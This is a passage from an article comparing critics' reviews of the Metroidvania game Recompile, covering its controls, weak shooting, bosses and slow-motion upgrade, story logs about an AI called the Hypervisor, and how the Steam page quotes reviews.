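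Some reviewers think the controls are fine. Rock Paper Shotgun found the movement "weighty and responsive", and TheXboxHub thought the jumping was easily the best part of the game. TheSixthAxis found the jumping accurate enough but said the level design makes it feel inaccurate. This seems to explain the disagreement, since a player who can't see an edge will misjudge the jump however well the controls work.

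Players can also lose a lot of time to mistakes. XboxEra's *Review | Recompile* (2021) says that players have eleven lives before they return to the last save point, and that save points are scarce in places. Its reviewer needed many attempts to get through the first part of HEX, then found another save point just around the corner. After six hours the reviewer had visited every region but hadn't finished, and still gave the game 7/10.

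### Weak guns and an easily missed upgrade

Few reviewers liked the shooting. NME's reviewer thought the guns felt weak, and could lose almost all of their own health before noticing a hit. According to both TheSixthAxis and Xbox Tavern, flying enemies often hover directly above the Program, where the player can't aim. Big Boss Battle's *Recompile — Coded With Limits* adds that the Program can't shoot in mid-air, an odd restriction in a game with so much jumping. TheXboxHub's reviewer, however, enjoyed the risk, because enemies do a lot of damage but killing one restores health.

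Opinions of the bosses vary more, and an upgrade that slows down time may be much of the reason. TheXboxHub's reviewer thought the bosses were impossible until finding it, then beat each one on the first try, but didn't much enjoy those wins because the bosses took so many bullets. Xbox Tavern's reviewer finished the game without the upgrade and discovered it only while going back for missed logs. NME's reviewer doubted that many people could win without it, but hated how much it slowed everything down.

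TheSixthAxis' reviewer really enjoyed the boss fights and found them fairer than the ordinary fights. They also thought the bosses looked incredible, with the pieces the player shoots off littering the arena. The reviewer started in TET, where Birch places the slow-motion ability, so they may have had it for every boss. But the review doesn't mention the ability, and the reviewer may just have liked the spectacle.

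### The favourable reviews

TheGamer's review, which OpenCritic credits to Cian Maher, gave the game 4.5/5. Maher calls it "a rare gem in a cave of unremarkable cobblestone" and urges readers to download it and tell their friends to do the same. Maher doesn't deny that the game is frustrating, but insists that this is the one kind of frustration that counts as praise. That is more a matter of taste than a reply to the critics. Maher was less forgiving of *Shenmue 3*, criticising its monotonous grinding.

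Screen Rant gave the game 4/5, but in the conclusion quoted on ResetEra, the reviewer calls it a "mixed bag" with combat that is "frustrating at best and infuriating at worst". The reviewer agrees with other critics about the fighting, but thinks swarms of enemies and boss fights are too rare to spoil the rest. The reviewer loved the world and the exploration, and recommends the game to people who like Metroidvanias and a challenge.

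Xbox Tavern's reviewer gave the game 9/10 but called combat its weakest part, found two of the bosses borderline unfair, and sometimes couldn't tell whether they had finished an objective. The reviewer also solved most of the hacking puzzles by guessing, and found that the menus, which imitate old text screens, hide useful information among decoration.

They disagree with Birch about exploration, which was their favourite part. They admit that odd-shaped platforms make the early jumps tricky, but they always felt they were making progress. They thought that new powers mostly arrived at the right time and made huge levels manageable, whereas Birch was often annoyed at having gone without a power for so long. The two seem to have had much the same experience, but it bothered Birch far more.

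Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer similarly called the game brilliant despite its frustrations. They spent hours trapped in a region they had entered too early, and would happily have removed the action.

### The quotes on the Steam page

Recompile's Steam page quotes three outlets under the heading "Reviews". The Screen Rant quote calls the game "a stunning experience that is addictive and immersive" but omits the next words in the review, "despite its faults".

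The Eurogamer quote, "Makes hacking look beautiful", very likely isn't from a review. hotgameznews' *Recompile is a Metroidvania that makes hacking look beautiful* (2019) reposts a preview by someone who tried the game and interviewed Dinh at EGX Rezzed, a games show. The repost doesn't name Eurogamer, but its headline contains the quote almost word for word. If that preview is the source, the praise is for an early version that the writer played more than two years before release.

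In the third quote, VG247's writer calls the game one of the best representations of code and neural networks they had seen in a game. This praise is for the Mainframe's appearance, which even the harsher critics mostly admired.

### The harshest reviews

David Flynn of Gaming Trend gave the game 45/100 and didn't finish it. Flynn rarely abandons a game under review, but this one "made me so mad I needed to put down the controller". Flynn found the Program slippery to control, and glare from the lighting hid the route. The Program moves slowly while aiming, and enemies barely pause between shots, so Flynn ended up standing still and hoping to hit them first.

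Flynn seems to have lost patience with the puzzles that have endless enemies, and argues that the player has to know the answer before starting and then carry it out in the middle of a fight. That is a serious design fault if it happens often, because most people learn what a circuit does by experimenting. Yet Flynn thought the storytelling was perhaps the best part of the game and compared it to *Tacoma* (2017), in which the player pieces together the lives of a space station's crew from recordings.

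Hardcore Gamer's 2.5/5 review criticizes the common trade-off of good looks and poor play. Its reviewer argues that the game would feel much the same without its visuals, and that Phigames put its artistic vision ahead of the level design. The reviewer has some praise for HEX, where the player can work out a route from landmarks, but doesn't discuss the story of the Hypervisor. OpenCritic lists one lower score, 4/10 from a Portuguese-language reviewer who called the hacking "basically irrelevant".

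### What they made of the story

TheXboxHub's Cade Davie, who gave the game 3/5, thought the logs were well written but sparse and unexciting, and that anyone who hears "rampant AI" can guess what happened. That guess might be wrong, since the logs describe no AI takeover. MonsterVine's reviewer found most of the writing engaging but familiar from any film about AI.

Big Boss Battle's reviewer came to care about the scientists and thought the lore was the best part of the game. But they expected some players to skip it, because it looks like a wall of text and the main dialogue mostly tells the player where to go next. NME's reviewer complained that *Recompile* doesn't make clear that players need the logs to finish the game, so anyone who skips them as background reading could run into trouble at the end.

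The logs are also awkward to track. Big Boss Battle's reviewer advises players to collect the full set before uploading any in the hub, because uploading them removes the only way to check what is missing.

Most reviewers praised the story without saying much about artificial intelligence. Push Square's reviewer (6/10) called it "surprisingly engaging", and TheSixthAxis' reviewer enjoyed a compelling tale about an AI and "how it went wrong", but neither discussed why. The summary of a Persian-language review on OpenCritic (7.5/10) names humans' dangerous relationship with technology as a theme. Birch and Flynn went further by considering how the scientists dealt with the Hypervisor.

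In a review for Slant Magazine, Riccio complains that *Recompile* leaves players to learn without direction, much as the Hypervisor had to. Dinh wanted the game's barriers to guide people, so the guidance probably just didn't work well enough, rather than being withheld to make players repeat the Hypervisor's education.

Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer came closest to questioning whether the player is doing the right thing. As the Mainframe came back to life, the reviewer went from asking "Why am I doing this?" to "Should I be doing this?", a change they credit more to the scenery than to the logs. The second question is a good one to ask about waking up a powerful machine, but the review doesn't pursue it.

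The endings got even less attention. Birch and the reviewers for Rock Paper Shotgun, Xbox Tavern, Gfinity Esports, XboxEra and Big Boss Battle all mention different outcomes or a "perfect" run, but none of the six describes how the game ends. Big Boss Battle's reviewer says only that the final sequence of the perfect run is exciting. XboxEra's reviewer lists the multiple endings among the game's strengths without having reached any of them, and may have relied on the review guide that Dear Villagers sent out. Avoiding spoilers is reasonable in a review, but as a result hardly anyone has said whether the new mind is convincing.

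### A later look back

Giant Bomb's *Indie Game of the Week 304* is a retrospective by a forum writer who was working through the Metroidvanias on Game Pass, so it predates the game's removal from the service in February 2023. The writer gave *Recompile* 3/5. They liked the conversations in the logs and loved how each movement upgrade opens up the world, but they found exploring dull and the Biosphere, one huge descending cave, confusing to search.

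The same writer noticed that some bosses drop health for the player even though all their attacks kill in one hit, and suspected that someone had changed the damage settings just before release. That would help explain why so many reviewers found the bosses unfair, but it is only a guess. Overall, the writer thought that Phigames had been too ambitious in a genre with very few 3D examples to learn from, and that a second attempt would probably go much better.
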